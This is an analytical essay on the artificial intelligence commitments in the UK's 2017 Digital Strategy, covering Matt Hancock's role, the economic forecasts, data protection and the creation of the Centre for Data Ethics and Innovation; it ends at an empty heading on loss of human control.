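# Matt Hancock and the AI commitments of the UK Digital Strategy of March 2017

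## The 2017 Digital Strategy and Matt Hancock's part in it

The British government published the UK Digital Strategy, a policy paper on the country's digital economy, on 1 March 2017. It covered subjects from broadband and basic computer skills to cyber security, and only a small part of it dealt with artificial intelligence. Karen Bradley, the Culture Secretary, issued it through the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Matt Hancock, a Conservative MP who later ran the health department during the Covid-19 pandemic, was Minister of State for Digital, one rank below Bradley, from July 2016 to January 2018. He was therefore in post for the last months of drafting, the launch and most of the strategy's first year.

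The *UK digital strategy (2017)* had seven strands: connectivity, skills and inclusion, the digital sectors, the wider economy, cyberspace, digital government, and the data economy. AI came up mainly in the digital sectors strand, which promised money and support for the AI industry, and in the data economy strand, which contained the few remarks on what might go wrong.

The Digital Strategy grew out of the Industrial Strategy green paper, which the government published on 23 January 2017 to consult on how the state should back British business as the country left the European Union. The UK government's *Executive summary* describes the Digital Strategy as the green paper's principles applied to the digital economy. Two of those principles matter for AI: government should build on industries where Britain was already strong, and any industry could come to ministers through an "open door"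 with proposals for a deal. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a speech of October 2017, Hancock described the Digital Strategy as embedded in the Industrial Strategy, with a separate 5G plan inside that, "like a set of Russian Dolls".

### What each kind of document commits a government to

In a green paper, ministers float ideas and ask for comments, but commit to almost nothing. In a strategy, they say what they will do, and critics can hold them to it, but Parliament does not vote on it and no court will enforce it. To give a commitment the force of law, ministers had to legislate, which they did for broadband but not for any of the AI promises. The Digital Economy Act 2017 provided for a broadband Universal Service Obligation, a right to request a decent connection.

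Ministers who commission a review from outsiders are free to reject its advice. A sector deal binds them more tightly, because government and an industry each make promises to the other. Johns reports in *UK launches £1bn AI fund at Imperial College London* that more than 50 technology companies and organisations helped to develop the AI sector deal of April 2018, which was to pay for 1,000 new AI PhDs. In March 2017, ministers had only commissioned a review that might inform such a deal.

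The AI promises below are sorted by strength and come from two chapters of the UK government's strategy, *3. The digital sectors* and *7. Data*.

| Kind of promise | Content |
|---|---|
| Money awarded | £17.3 million in research council grants for robotics and AI in universities |
| Review commissioned | Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti to study how the AI industry could grow |
| Findings to be "considered" | The Government Office for Science's AI report of November 2016 |
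| Findings to be "considered" | A study by the Royal Society and the British Academy, still under way |
| Existing measure restated | The Alan Turing Institute for data research, launched in 2015 |
| Existing measure restated | The Digital Catapult, a centre for digital businesses with AI among its interests |
| Existing measure restated | A consultation on a new Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, with robotics and AI on the list |
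| Existing measure restated | The Data Science Ethical Framework, guidance for civil servants from May 2016 |

Only the items in the first two rows were new. Counting driverless cars as AI would add much more previously announced funding, including the £100 million for test facilities that the Chancellor announced in the 2016 Autumn Statement.

The chapters now online probably keep their original wording, although they carry the date 11 September 2023. The change log on the strategy's main page records a single update, a notice pointing readers to the newer strategy of 2022. Research Live (2017), a trade news site, quoted sentences from the data chapter on 2 March 2017 that match today's text.

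### Fourteen months from consultation to launch

Hancock inherited the strategy from Ed Vaizey, who had opened a public call for ideas on 29 December 2015 with a deadline of 19 January, according to Out-Law's *Businesses encouraged to help shape new UK digital strategy*. The plan at that stage was oriented towards Europe. In *Digital Single Market Consultations and Progress to Date*, Vaizey (2016) called the Digital Single Market, the EU's project for a common online market, one of the keys to digital growth. On 4 February his department told Parliament that the strategy would be published in "early 2016" (*Digital Technology*).

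Britain voted to leave the EU in June, Theresa May replaced David Cameron as prime minister, and Hancock took over the digital brief in July. Holyrood's *New digital minister Matt Hancock faces calls for digital strategy* pointed out that the strategy was by then six months overdue. Ministers then promised it before Christmas but missed that date too.

In June 2016 the Commons Science and Technology Committee published a report on digital skills with 27 recommendations, seven of which referred to the coming strategy. Governments usually reply to such reports within two months, but this reply arrived on 5 January 2017. Out-Law's *UK government under pressure to reveal digital strategy* reports that Stephen Metcalfe, the committee's chair, complained that the reply gave no information on how ministers would deal with those seven. In an open letter to Hancock, carried in Silicon UK's *MPs 'Disappointed'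 At Lack Of Government Digital Strategy*, Metcalfe also asked why the strategy was still a "work-in-progress" when Vaizey had said in March 2016 that it was already written and lacked only a publication date. Hancock wrote back on 24 January about the late reply.

The government attributed the delay to the referendum. Ministers told the Commons business committee that they had been consulting the digital industries about their priorities since the vote. That explains the second half of 2016, but not why a text that Vaizey thought was finished in March was still unpublished when the vote took place in June. The government offered no comment on that period, according to Silicon UK's *Government Blames Brexit For Digital Strategy Delay*. The law firm Burges Salmon (2017) gave a likely reason: the government had postponed publication from spring 2016 until after the referendum.

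It is hard to tell how much of the text changed in the meantime. Verdict noticed that references to the Digital Single Market had gone. The AI review, at least in the form it took, must also have been a late addition, because ministers tied it to sector deals, which they had proposed only in January 2017.

### "A framework, not a single document"

Before the strategy was published, people who had seen an early draft said that much of it rehashed earlier initiatives, and feared that Brexit was taking up too much of the government's attention, according to The Drum's *UK government's much-anticipated digital strategy to prioritise AI and skills*. After publication, Louise Haigh, Labour's spokesperson on the digital economy, attacked its "recycled announcement and meagre commitments" (ISPreview, 2017). Experts told the BBC that it lacked detail.

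Haigh was criticising the broadband plans when she said ministers had announced the same fund for the fourth time. On AI, the charge of repeating old announcements is about half right. The grants and the review, which were the substance of the AI offer, were new, but much of the rest was old. The data chapter's account of what AI is good for, including translation services, search engines and spam filters, follows the Government Office for Science's *Artificial intelligence* (November 2016, in the table above) almost word for word. The chapter's definition of AI came from a Commons committee report of October 2016.

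The government had written a kind of answer into the strategy before most critics spoke. The closing chapter, the UK government's *Summary and Annex* (2017), describes the strategy as "a framework, and an ongoing commitment to progress, not a single document", and the executive summary has a shorter version of this line. Ministers promised to keep talking to the industry through a new forum, which became the Digital Economy Council, chaired by Bradley. When the council first met, UKAuthority's *DCMS launches Digital Economy Council* presented the meeting as a reply to critics who thought the strategy was a flop.

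The description was fair enough for AI. A review is a first step, and anyone judging the strategy in March 2017 had to wait for Hall and Pesenti to report. But it is also hard to show that a framework has failed. Ministers set a target for the digital sectors as a whole to contribute £200 billion to the economy by 2025, and they set none for AI.

### Who answered for what

Bradley, the Culture Secretary, was the public face of the launch. According to *Karen Bradley's UK Digital Strategy Speech*, she told the audience on 1 March, "We have taken our time getting it absolutely right," then went through all seven strands and announced the AI review and the research money. Three days earlier DCMS had previewed the AI measures in a press release, the UK government's *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector*. It quotes Bradley, Hall and Greg Clark, the Business Secretary,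 but not Hancock.

Clark was there because his department, Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), was responsible for much of this. It ran the Industrial Strategy, where the idea of sector deals came from, and funded the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which was to award the £17.3 million. The only new money for AI in the DCMS document therefore came from BEIS's budget.

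On launch day, Hancock told the Commons about the strategy in a written statement. Hancock (2017) listed the seven strands and said they would "cement our position as a world-leading digital economy". The statement mentioned AI once, as the latest item in a proud history of British invention, and did not mention the review or the grants.

Two weeks later, on 14 March, Hancock answered two written questions related to the strategy. One was about digital skills, and the other asked what Bradley was doing to prepare for AI's effect on the workplace. His reply to the second, in *Employment*, is the clearest example from that spring of him answering for AI policy in his own name. He pointed to the Government Office for Science report and the review by Hall and Pesenti, and said the government was "looking at ways to support people throughout their working lives".

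Hancock's answer was thin. The MP had asked about steps, but Hancock listed a report that described the problem, a review with a different purpose and a general intention. Ministers had asked Hall and Pesenti to review how to help the AI industry grow. Their remit covered the industry's shortage of skills, but not what should happen to workers whom AI displaced.

Hancock also reported on the strategy's progress. In October 2017 he went through it strand by strand for the Institute of Directors, a business lobby, in a speech published as *The Seven Pillars of the Digital Strategy*. He did so again in November in *The Foothills of the Digital Age*. He did not mention the £17.3 million in either speech. In October he discussed AI under data, raising questions of ethics and discrimination and praising the newly published Hall–Pesenti report. In November he mentioned AI only in passing, as one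 of the technologies that new regional tech hubs would support.

In October Hancock said that the government and its partners had "already over-delivered" on a promise of more than four million digital training places. In November he repeated the claim but put the figure at a little over two million. Some of the companies' pledges ran to 2020, so he may have meant that delivery was ahead of schedule, but he did not say so.

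Hancock was therefore the minister who explained the strategy to Parliament and to business, but that does not make him its author. Vaizey had a text before Hancock arrived, Bradley issued the final one, and none of these documents shows who wrote the passages on AI. Hancock was, however, involved in two of the older items in the table. He had launched the Data Science Ethical Framework in his previous job, and he had signed the foreword to the Government Office for Science report.

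### The outlook Hancock brought from the Cabinet Office

Before July 2016 Hancock was Minister for the Cabinet Office, responsible for the civil service and for putting government services online. In that post he told civil servants that automation would free them to think and manage, "but it also means the jobs will be different", UKAuthority reported. In May 2016 he promised help for people who lost their jobs to automation and needed to retrain, according to McCaskill (2016) in *UK Government*.

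Hancock set out the reasoning most fully on 19 May 2016, when he launched the Data Science Ethical Framework. He said that some people worried machines would take all the jobs, but that others had worried about this before, from the Luddites to Keynes to Harold Wilson, and "history has proved them wrong every time". He gave the economist's argument that the amount of work is not fixed. Technology raises productivity and cuts costs, people spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates new jobs. In *Data Science Ethical Framework launch*, Hancock also granted that the change would be disruptive and said that government should support the people it hit.

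The argument is reasonable as a claim about the total number of jobs over the long run. It is much less informative about who loses work, or for how long, and it assumes that the next technology will behave like the earlier ones.

In the best-known line of the speech, Hancock said, "The biggest risk would be to do nothing." He meant specifically the risk that government would miss the chance to improve people's lives with data science. He also supported safeguards. He was launching ethical guidelines at the time, and he valued them partly because they would make officials confident enough to use the new techniques.

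Six months later, as digital minister, he sounded a little more guarded. In his foreword to the Government Office for Science report, he compared AI to the steam-powered economy of the 19th century and called it a "huge opportunity" for the UK. He also wrote that AI posed new questions about ethics and governance, and that the country had to be ready with answers.

Hancock did not change his position on jobs. "The risk to jobs comes from not adopting new technologies," he told a parliamentary group on 16 October 2017, the day before the Institute of Directors speech appeared. Earlier in the talk, he had said that the new technologies were "materially different to what has come before", with exponential effects. If that is right, the record of the Luddites, Keynes and Wilson is weaker evidence than he had suggested in 2016. He did not explain why the old pattern should still hold.

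## AI as an economic opportunity

Ministers based the economic case for AI on four claims: Britain led in AI research, it often failed to turn discoveries into business, other countries wanted the same industry, and the state could help most by removing obstacles and letting companies lead. All four appear in the strategy's chapter *The digital sectors*, though ministers never set them out together.

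The claim that Britain led in research rested mostly on reputation. Ministers called British universities and laboratories "world-class" but gave no measure of how their AI work ranked. They had a little evidence that Britain failed to profit from its research. British universities produced about as many spin-off companies as American ones but registered far fewer patents. However, the ministers' examples of lost opportunities, medical imaging and biotechnology, did not come from AI, and patents are a poor guide to software because it is hard to patent in Europe.

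The UK Digital Strategy implied, without arguing the point, that Britain faced foreign competition in AI. It aimed to make Britain "the best place in the world" for digital business and to back technologies where the country could take an industrial lead, but it did not compare Britain's AI industry with America's or China's. Finally, ministers worked on the principle that companies know better than officials what their industry needs, so they asked Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti to look for obstacles in skills, data and finance, and invited the industry to propose a deal.

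The spending did not fit well with the diagnosis that Britain was strong in research but weak in commerce, because the new AI grants went to universities. Ministers also promised £400 million more for venture capital through the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, but that money was for companies of every kind.

### The £654 billion forecast

In a press release of February 2017, DCMS cited an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could add about £654 billion ($814 billion) to the UK economy by 2035. The Hall–Pesenti review gave the same forecast of $814 billion as £630 billion. The exchange rate explains the difference. The press release implies a rate of $1.245 to the pound and the review $1.292, and the pound rose by about that much between February and the summer of 2017.

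In *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, published by Accenture in 2016, Purdy and Daugherty compared two versions of the year 2035, with modelling help from the economics consultancy Frontier Economics. They put the UK's gross value added (GVA, the value of what an economy produces less the goods and services used up) at $3,206 billion without AI and $4,020 billion with it, an increase of 25%. The $814 billion difference is one year's extra output, not a total built up over two decades.

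The figure is also an estimate of the gain to the whole economy, from every firm that uses AI. The subheading of the UK government press release called AI "a sector which could add" that amount, which confuses the companies that make AI with the much larger number that might use it.

To get the figure, Purdy and Daugherty treated work as a collection of tasks that either a person or a machine could do. They took the share of tasks open to machines from research by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne on how susceptible jobs are to computerisation. They assumed that firms would realise half of this potential by 2035 and adjusted that estimate for how well each country absorbs new technology. They then put the result into a growth model adapted from one by the economist Robin Hanson.

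The forecast treats AI as a new factor of production, alongside labour and capital. If AI only made the economy more efficient in general, as economists usually assume of new technology, the estimated gain for the UK would be about $78 billion, less than a tenth of the headline figure. The forecast also assumes that employment stays constant in the long run, so it cannot be evidence that AI is safe for jobs.

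According to Accenture's announcement on Business Wire, AI could raise the UK's annual growth from 2.5% to 3.9% "by 2035". That could mean faster growth every year or only at the end, and the difference is large. One year at 3.9% instead of 2.5% leaves the economy about 1.4% bigger than it would have been, and the effect compounds. Starting from 2016 and using Accenture's $3,206 billion as the baseline gives these results:

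| When growth is faster | Extra output in 2035 |
|---|---|
| 3.9% in 2035 only | about $44 billion |
| Growth climbs in equal yearly steps from 2.5% to 3.9% | about $467 billion |
| 3.9% every year | about $943 billion |

Reaching $814 billion takes about 17 years of growth at the full 3.9%. Purdy and Daugherty gave no year-by-year path, but their total requires the boost to arrive by about 2018 and last. British economic growth stayed below the 2.5% baseline from 2018 to 2025, except in the rebound from the pandemic.

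### What the economy looks like so far

In 2024 Britain had more than 5,800 AI companies, with revenue of £23.9 billion and gross value added of £11.8 billion, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025). Revenue had more than doubled in two years and employment had risen from about 50,000 to more than 86,000, according to the Economics Observatory's *The rise of artificial intelligence*. These figures are estimates, because official statistics have no industry code for AI. The £11.8 billion is not comparable with the £654 billion, because it excludes the benefits to organisations that buy AI, such as banks and hospitals.

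Adoption is closer to what Accenture was modelling. The share of UK businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). Interviewers spoke to 3,503 businesses between January and April for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026).

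The use of AI has not yet led to much measurable gain. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the UK, the US, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, far more than in the British government's survey, probably because the two surveys reached different kinds of firm. But nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average they expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, which is about the gain needed every year to meet Accenture's forecast.

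The government now has its own estimate, which is much lower than Accenture's. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth, equivalent to £55–140 billion of GVA in 2030. The central estimate is £120 billion, and Narayan called the range "hugely uncertain" (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*). A growth path consistent with Accenture's total would give a gain of about £390 billion in 2030, at the press release's exchange rate. Narayan was answering a question about the £400 billion in the government's AI plan of January 2025. Ministers had taken that headline figure from a report commissioned by Google, which, like Accenture, the source of their earlier one, has an interest in selling AI.

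The 2016 forecast could still come true, because 2035 is nine years away and today's AI can do far more than the AI of 2016. But if AI has added nothing so far, the economy would have to grow by about 5.1% a year until 2035 to end up 25% larger than it would at the baseline rate of 2.5%. That is a boost of about 2.6 percentage points a year, twice the top of the government's range.

The UK economy shows some signs of picking up. It grew by 0.4% in the second quarter of 2026, and information and communications contributed almost half of that, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026). Companies also spent heavily on computer hardware. This mostly reflects firms building and selling AI rather than what customers gain from it. Growth figures alone also can't establish AI's effect, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI. The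 Office for National Statistics is compiling a separate account to measure that effect, as described in its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

### £17.3 million for robotics and AI

The government offered £17.3 million in grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, compared with a potential economic gain of £654 billion a year. The grants included £6.5 million of capital investment to support collaboration in a national network of robotics researchers. Ministers named two projects, both in robotics. The University of Manchester was to lead one on robots that could work by themselves in hazardous places such as nuclear facilities, and researchers at Imperial College London were to work on tiny surgical robots.

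The newly announced grants may not have been extra money. DCMS called them a "funding boost", but a research council awards grants every year from its existing budget, and ministers did not say they had increased the budget to pay for these. The strategy also mentions £4.7 billion of additional research funding from the 2016 Autumn Statement, but does not link the grants to it. The sum was also small, at about 1.3% of the £1.3 billion that the strategy says the UK spent on digital research in an average year.

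Hancock told a House of Lords committee in December 2017 that the government had just over £1 billion for full-fibre and 5G networks. That was nearly 60 times the value of the AI grants. The comparison shows that AI was a minor item of spending in 2017, but it is weak evidence of which technology ministers thought more important, because building networks costs more than paying researchers.

More money for AI could come from the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which was to support technologies from early research through to commercialisation and so suited the diagnosis better than university grants did. Ministers set four tests for it:

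- the world market should be large or growing fast
- Britain should have the research and the businesses to serve it
- the benefits to society and the economy should be significant
- there should be evidence that government support would make a difference

Robotics and AI, a category that included driverless vehicles and drones, was one of eight candidates in the consultation. It could easily pass the first three tests, but the fourth was harder because private investors were already funding AI.

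### "Automate work, but humanise jobs"

Hancock's own economic case was mostly about work. In his October 2017 talk to the parliamentary group, he cited the RSA, a charity that researches social policy, for his claim that failing to adopt technology put jobs at risk. He said the goal was to "automate work, but humanise jobs", with machines doing dangerous, boring or repetitive tasks and people doing creative, empathetic or interactive ones.

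He had used the slogan before, when he presented a workforce plan for the civil service, as UKAuthority reported. He used it again in his speech on technology at the Margaret Thatcher Conference on Security, where he added that he was descended from the Hancocks who had led the Luddites in Nottinghamshire.

Lord Henley, a business minister who appeared with Hancock before the Lords committee, explained why holding back would cost jobs, which Hancock had not done in October. Henley said firms that failed to modernise would probably go out of business, while those that brought in new ideas would thrive. That is a good argument for any one firm with competitors, but it does not show that firms adopting AI will keep all their staff. A country could lose jobs whether or not its firms adopt AI. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over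 three years, while employees expected AI to raise it by 0.5%.

"Humanise jobs" was also more a hope than a policy. Hancock backed it with coding lessons from the age of eight, free basic digital training for adults and a partnership to coordinate companies' training schemes. These might help people find new work, but would not make that work more humane. His division of labour between people and machines is also less convincing now that AI systems write, draw and hold conversations.

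### Lord Puttnam and the sale of British companies

The strategy listed foreign purchases of British companies among its "investment success stories". They included the Japanese group SoftBank's £24.3 billion purchase of the chip designer ARM, and American companies' purchases of two smaller firms that used machine learning. Microsoft bought SwiftKey, and Twitter bought Magic Pony. In the same chapter, ministers credited public innovation funding with helping both of these smaller firms succeed.

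According to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, Lord Puttnam, a Labour peer and former film producer, asked Hancock on 12 December 2017 whether he was worried that large American companies were buying most of the promising AI start-ups. Puttnam said that Germany, Japan, South Korea, France and China all had policies to keep the businesses they built, and that Britain did not. He called the sale of ARM tragic, but mistakenly spoke as if the buyer were Chinese.

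Hancock replied that "one person's sale is another person's investment". He wanted people to develop and use AI in Britain, whoever owned the companies. He said that founders who sold their companies put the money into new start-ups, that Silicon Valley had become rich this way, and that Britain had started a generation later. Meanwhile, the British Business Bank was helping to fill the gap and backed about 40% of the capital at some stages of the market.

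Puttnam then asked why Britain did not use golden shares, which let a government veto a sale. Hancock answered that welcoming investment sometimes "means allowing people to buy the equity".

Hancock had a point about start-ups. Early investors put money in because they hope to sell, and a government veto would make that harder. SoftBank had also promised to double ARM's British workforce. But the £24.3 billion it paid for ARM went to shareholders, not into the company. Because ARM was listed, most of the money went to ordinary shareholders rather than founders looking for start-ups to back. Hancock gave no figure for how much was reinvested. He also did not answer Puttnam's concern that a foreign owner can later move the research or sell the company again.

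SoftBank did agree to sell ARM again, to the American chipmaker Nvidia, in 2020. It abandoned the sale in 2022 after regulators objected, and listed the company in New York in 2023. By then Britain had tightened its takeover law. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block takeovers that threaten national security, and buyers must notify them of many deals in 17 sensitive fields, including AI. The act gives Puttnam part of what he wanted, but ministers cannot use it to keep a company British for purely economic reasons.

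British AI companies still depend on foreign investors for their largest fundraisings. UK investors provide the most money overall, but international investors, including Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank, account for 60% of the value of the top 20 fundraisings, according to Burges Salmon. Hancock said that catching up would take a generation, so it is too early, after nine years, to say he was wrong.

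Politicians have meanwhile moved towards Puttnam's view. The government now aims to secure the UK's first trillion-dollar technology company. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has put more emphasis on British ownership and "tech sovereignty", BNN Bloomberg reported. In September, British technology bosses asked the government for more than £20 billion for AI infrastructure under national control (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*). A month later, Narayan was warned that Britain could become a "high value AI customer" unless ministers invested in domestic firms (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*).

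## Data, public trust and the risks of AI

The strategy's few remarks on AI's risks came in its chapter on data. Ministers regarded data as a raw material that firms and public bodies already own in bulk but mostly leave unused. It becomes valuable when someone analyses it or combines it with data from elsewhere. But much of it is about people, who will share it only if they trust those who hold it, so privacy law and ethics were partly conditions for growth. The UK government's *Data* states that for Britain to benefit fully, "the public needs to know that their personal data is safe".

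This reasoning doesn't separate trust from trustworthiness. People can trust a firm that misuses their data and distrust one that is careful with it, so a government could raise trust through better publicity as well as better protection. People also hand data to companies they say they distrust, which suggests that low trust holds back the data economy less than ministers thought. Their main success story was Citymapper, a journey-planning app on an estimated half of London's iPhones. It doesn't show whether low trust holds companies back, because it grew out of public transport data, which raised few privacy problems.

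### Where the figures came from

Ministers said that data could benefit the economy by up to £241 billion between 2015 and 2020. The figure came from a February 2016 study by CEBR, an economics consultancy, and SAS, which sells data analysis software. It covered only big data analytics, the use of software to find patterns in very large datasets. CEBR estimated that the Internet of Things, everyday objects with an internet connection, would bring another £81 billion. The £241 billion averages about £40 billion a year, or 2% of the economy. Because it is a six-year total, it is not comparable with Accenture's one-year forecast for AI.

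The claim that most companies analyse just 12% of their data is weaker. It came from a 2014 comparison by Forrester, an American research firm, of products for storing and processing big datasets. The companies estimated the share themselves, and they were not specifically British. The other 88% is not necessarily wasted, because a firm's data includes duplicates, backups and logs that nobody would pay to analyse.

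The evidence on trust was better. An April 2016 survey for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, found that only one in four UK adults trusted businesses with their personal information. Hancock told the Institute of Directors in October 2017 that more than 80% of people felt they did not have complete control over their data online. That figure is weaker evidence about trust, since few people have complete control over anything they do online.

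### What became of three promises

Ministers promised to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's new privacy law, by May 2018. This was an easy promise to make because the regulation would take effect automatically in every member state on 25 May, when Britain would still be a member. Parliament passed the accompanying Data Protection Act two days before the deadline. The real choice was whether to keep the rules after Brexit. Britain kept them because ministers wanted data to keep flowing to and from the EU, and in 2021 the EU accepted that British law gave enough protection.

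The GDPR probably did more to address unfair AI than anything in the strategy's passage on AI, although ministers did not present it as an AI measure. It limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. In *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee expected it to give people a "right to explanation" of such decisions, though lawyers have since disputed whether it goes that far.

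Parliament loosened these limits in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept some safeguards, including the right to ask for a human to step in. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan, the AI minister, which regulators could block a risky AI system before anyone used it. The main example he could think of was the act's conditions on automated decisions, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

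The second promise concerned anonymised data. A hospital can remove names from its records before sharing them, but someone may still identify the patients by matching the records with other information. Ministers promised stronger sanctions for "deliberate and negligent" re-identification. By October, Hancock was talking about new criminal offences for people who did this "intentionally or through pure recklessness". That promise was narrower, because a person is reckless only if they see the risk and take it anyway, whereas failing to take reasonable care is enough for negligence.

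The Data Protection Act followed Hancock's version, making it a crime to re-identify people knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the organisation that had anonymised the data. Courts can fine offenders but not imprison them, and researchers testing whether anonymisation works have a defence. Ministers therefore used the criminal law to keep their promise on deliberate misuse but not on carelessness, though the ICO can still fine an organisation that fails to protect personal data.

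Ministers also promised to appoint a Chief Data Officer to lead on data across government. This needed no new law, but it took the longest. In September 2020 the UK government's *Government publishes new strategy to kickstart data revolution across the UK* still listed the post among its "plans". By 2024 Craig Suckling held the job.

### The definition of AI and the warning

The strategy describes AI as a set of statistical tools that form "intelligent software that specialises in a single area or task". Ministers credited this definition to the Commons committee, which had taken it from written evidence from Transpolitica, a think tank that favours using technology to enhance human beings. Karran (2016) wrote the definition for Transpolitica in *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, after listing several kinds of AI, including artificial general intelligence, and explaining that the briefing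 would cover only narrow AI.

The committee kept some of this caution and offered the definition as a loose account of AI "as it currently stands". Ministers dropped that qualification, so a description of one kind of AI in 2016 became the government's description of AI in general. It does not fit today's leading models, which translate, write software and hold conversations.

Ministers also passed over the rest of the evidence. Karran warned that automation could threaten up to 15 million British jobs and that retraining might not keep up, and said the government should look into a basic income.

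Ministers followed the definition with a warning that, as people used AI more, the country would need to consider how to stop it from discriminating unfairly or making "judgmental, prejudicial or dangerous decisions". Most of this warning is about unfairness. Only the word "dangerous" is about safety, and ministers gave no example of what they meant by it.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report had already given examples of the risks. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, probably because its training data included too few of them. Nobody could fully explain a winning move by AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Innovate UK, a government agency, had told the committee there was no clear way to verify a system whose behaviour changes over time. The committee thought it was too soon to regulate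 the whole field, but wanted careful scrutiny to begin immediately.

Ministers responded in the strategy only by promising to "consider carefully" the Government Office for Science report and the unfinished study by the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and the humanities.

### Separating growth from ethics

The two studies were to "complement, but remain separate from" Hall and Pesenti's review of the AI industry. This separation made sense because reviewers with one question can report quickly. Hall and Pesenti took less than eight months, and they could recommend more doctoral places without first settling what makes an algorithm fair. Pesenti also ran an AI company, so he was well placed to say what the industry needed but not to judge its ethics.

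The main argument against separating growth from regulation is that decisions about growth can limit the later choice of rules. Data is the clearest example. Hall and Pesenti proposed data trusts, which are agreements for sharing data securely, to give AI developers more data. Giving a company access to patients' records affects both growth and patients' rights, so it is hard to decide on the two separately.

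The academies' study also went beyond ethics. The Royal Society (2016) said the study was meant to recommend ways of governing data and machine learning that would keep the UK "a world leader". In January 2017 the study's chairs, Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expert advice to find "the soundest regulation" (Royal Society, 2017).

Running separate studies did not delay the ethics work. The academies reported in June 2017, four months before Hall and Pesenti, and called for a new body to oversee how organisations govern data. Ministers were slower to act on that advice. They signed the AI sector deal with industry in April 2018, but the new ethics body did not start work until late that year. The delay probably did little harm to the deal, because most of the money was for things like research and training, which the country would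 have wanted under almost any rules. It mattered more for data sharing, because the policy there consisted mainly of rules.

### Hancock's "gap"

The new body was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the Conservatives had promised in their manifesto of May 2017 and the Chancellor funded in the November Budget. In his October speech, Hancock had given an example of the questions it would face. He asked, without answering, which characteristics an algorithm should use to set an insurance premium. The law already limited the use of sex, because a European court ruling that took effect in 2012 stopped insurers from charging men and women different premiums. But an algorithm can get round such a rule by using something that correlates with sex, such as a person's job.

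In December he gave the Lords AI committee a better reason for having the centre. He said makers of driverless cars had to program choices that human drivers make without thinking, and did not want to settle the ethics themselves. He thought it reasonable for them to call this "a social decision, not their commercial decision". Verdict reported that he made a similar point at a conference on AI ethics held by techUK, the technology trade body.

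Lord Holmes of Richmond asked Hancock how the centre would avoid overlapping with other institutions, including the Alan Turing Institute. Hancock said ministers had considered merging the centre with the institute but had decided against it because the institute took sponsorship from companies and did AI work directly for them. "We want a gap between those institutions," he said, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

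This was a change of policy. In 2016 the government had agreed to set up a Council of Data Ethics inside the Turing Institute, and the Commons committee wanted a standing commission on AI there too. Hancock's objection applies to both and is sound, since the public would have reason to doubt an ethics body if its host depended on the companies the body was judging.

But the gap protected the centre only from industry's money. Hancock also wanted its staff to be "public advocates of the benefits of this technology", within reason, and to oversee the development of data trusts. By June 2018, helping to design these trusts had become a core function of the centre, according to Wired-Gov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*. Ministers gave the ethics body part of the work of promoting growth after keeping ethics out of the growth review. The centre also belonged to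 Hancock's department, so it depended on ministers for its budget and remit.

### The comparison with the fertility regulator

Hancock told the Lords that the best analogy for the centre was the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which oversees fertility treatment and embryo research. He said it had led the ethical thinking on a promising but troubling technology, and he wanted a similar body for AI, with "ethicists who understand what should be done" alongside the technical experts. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, had already recommended the same model to MPs in May 2016, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016).

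The fertility authority, however, has legal powers. After an inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984, Parliament passed a law in 1990 that required clinics to have a licence and barred researchers from keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. People trust the authority largely because it can refuse a licence. Hancock's centre would have no such power. Later in the session he said it would be more like the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises ministers on roads, railways and energy and "recommends changes rather than executing them". That may have been the right design for a new technology, but it would make the centre very different from the fertility authority.

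Viscount Ridley, a Conservative peer, also objected that fertility treatment is a single industry, whereas AI is more like electricity, which every industry uses. Hancock agreed and called the distinction "mission-critical". He thought each regulator should deal with AI in its own field. He also argued that the ICO already "regulates the core of AI", because "ultimately AI is a big-data technology".

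This also best explains why ministers had discussed AI's risks in a chapter on data. Treating those risks as a data issue works well for loan decisions or medical records, but badly for an AI system that can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon, because the danger has little to do with anyone's personal data.

The centre took up the strategy's warning in November 2020, when it published a review of bias in algorithms used in recruitment, finance, policing and local government. It recommended that public bodies be required to disclose when algorithms play a significant part in decisions about people. Ministers introduced a standard for such disclosures a year later, and in 2024 they made it compulsory for central government departments.

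Ministers said they would give the centre a basis in law but never did. They let its advisory board lapse in 2023, and in February 2024 they renamed the remaining organisation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside the science and technology department. A body set up by its own act of Parliament, like the fertility authority, would have been much harder to wind down.

### Loss of human control

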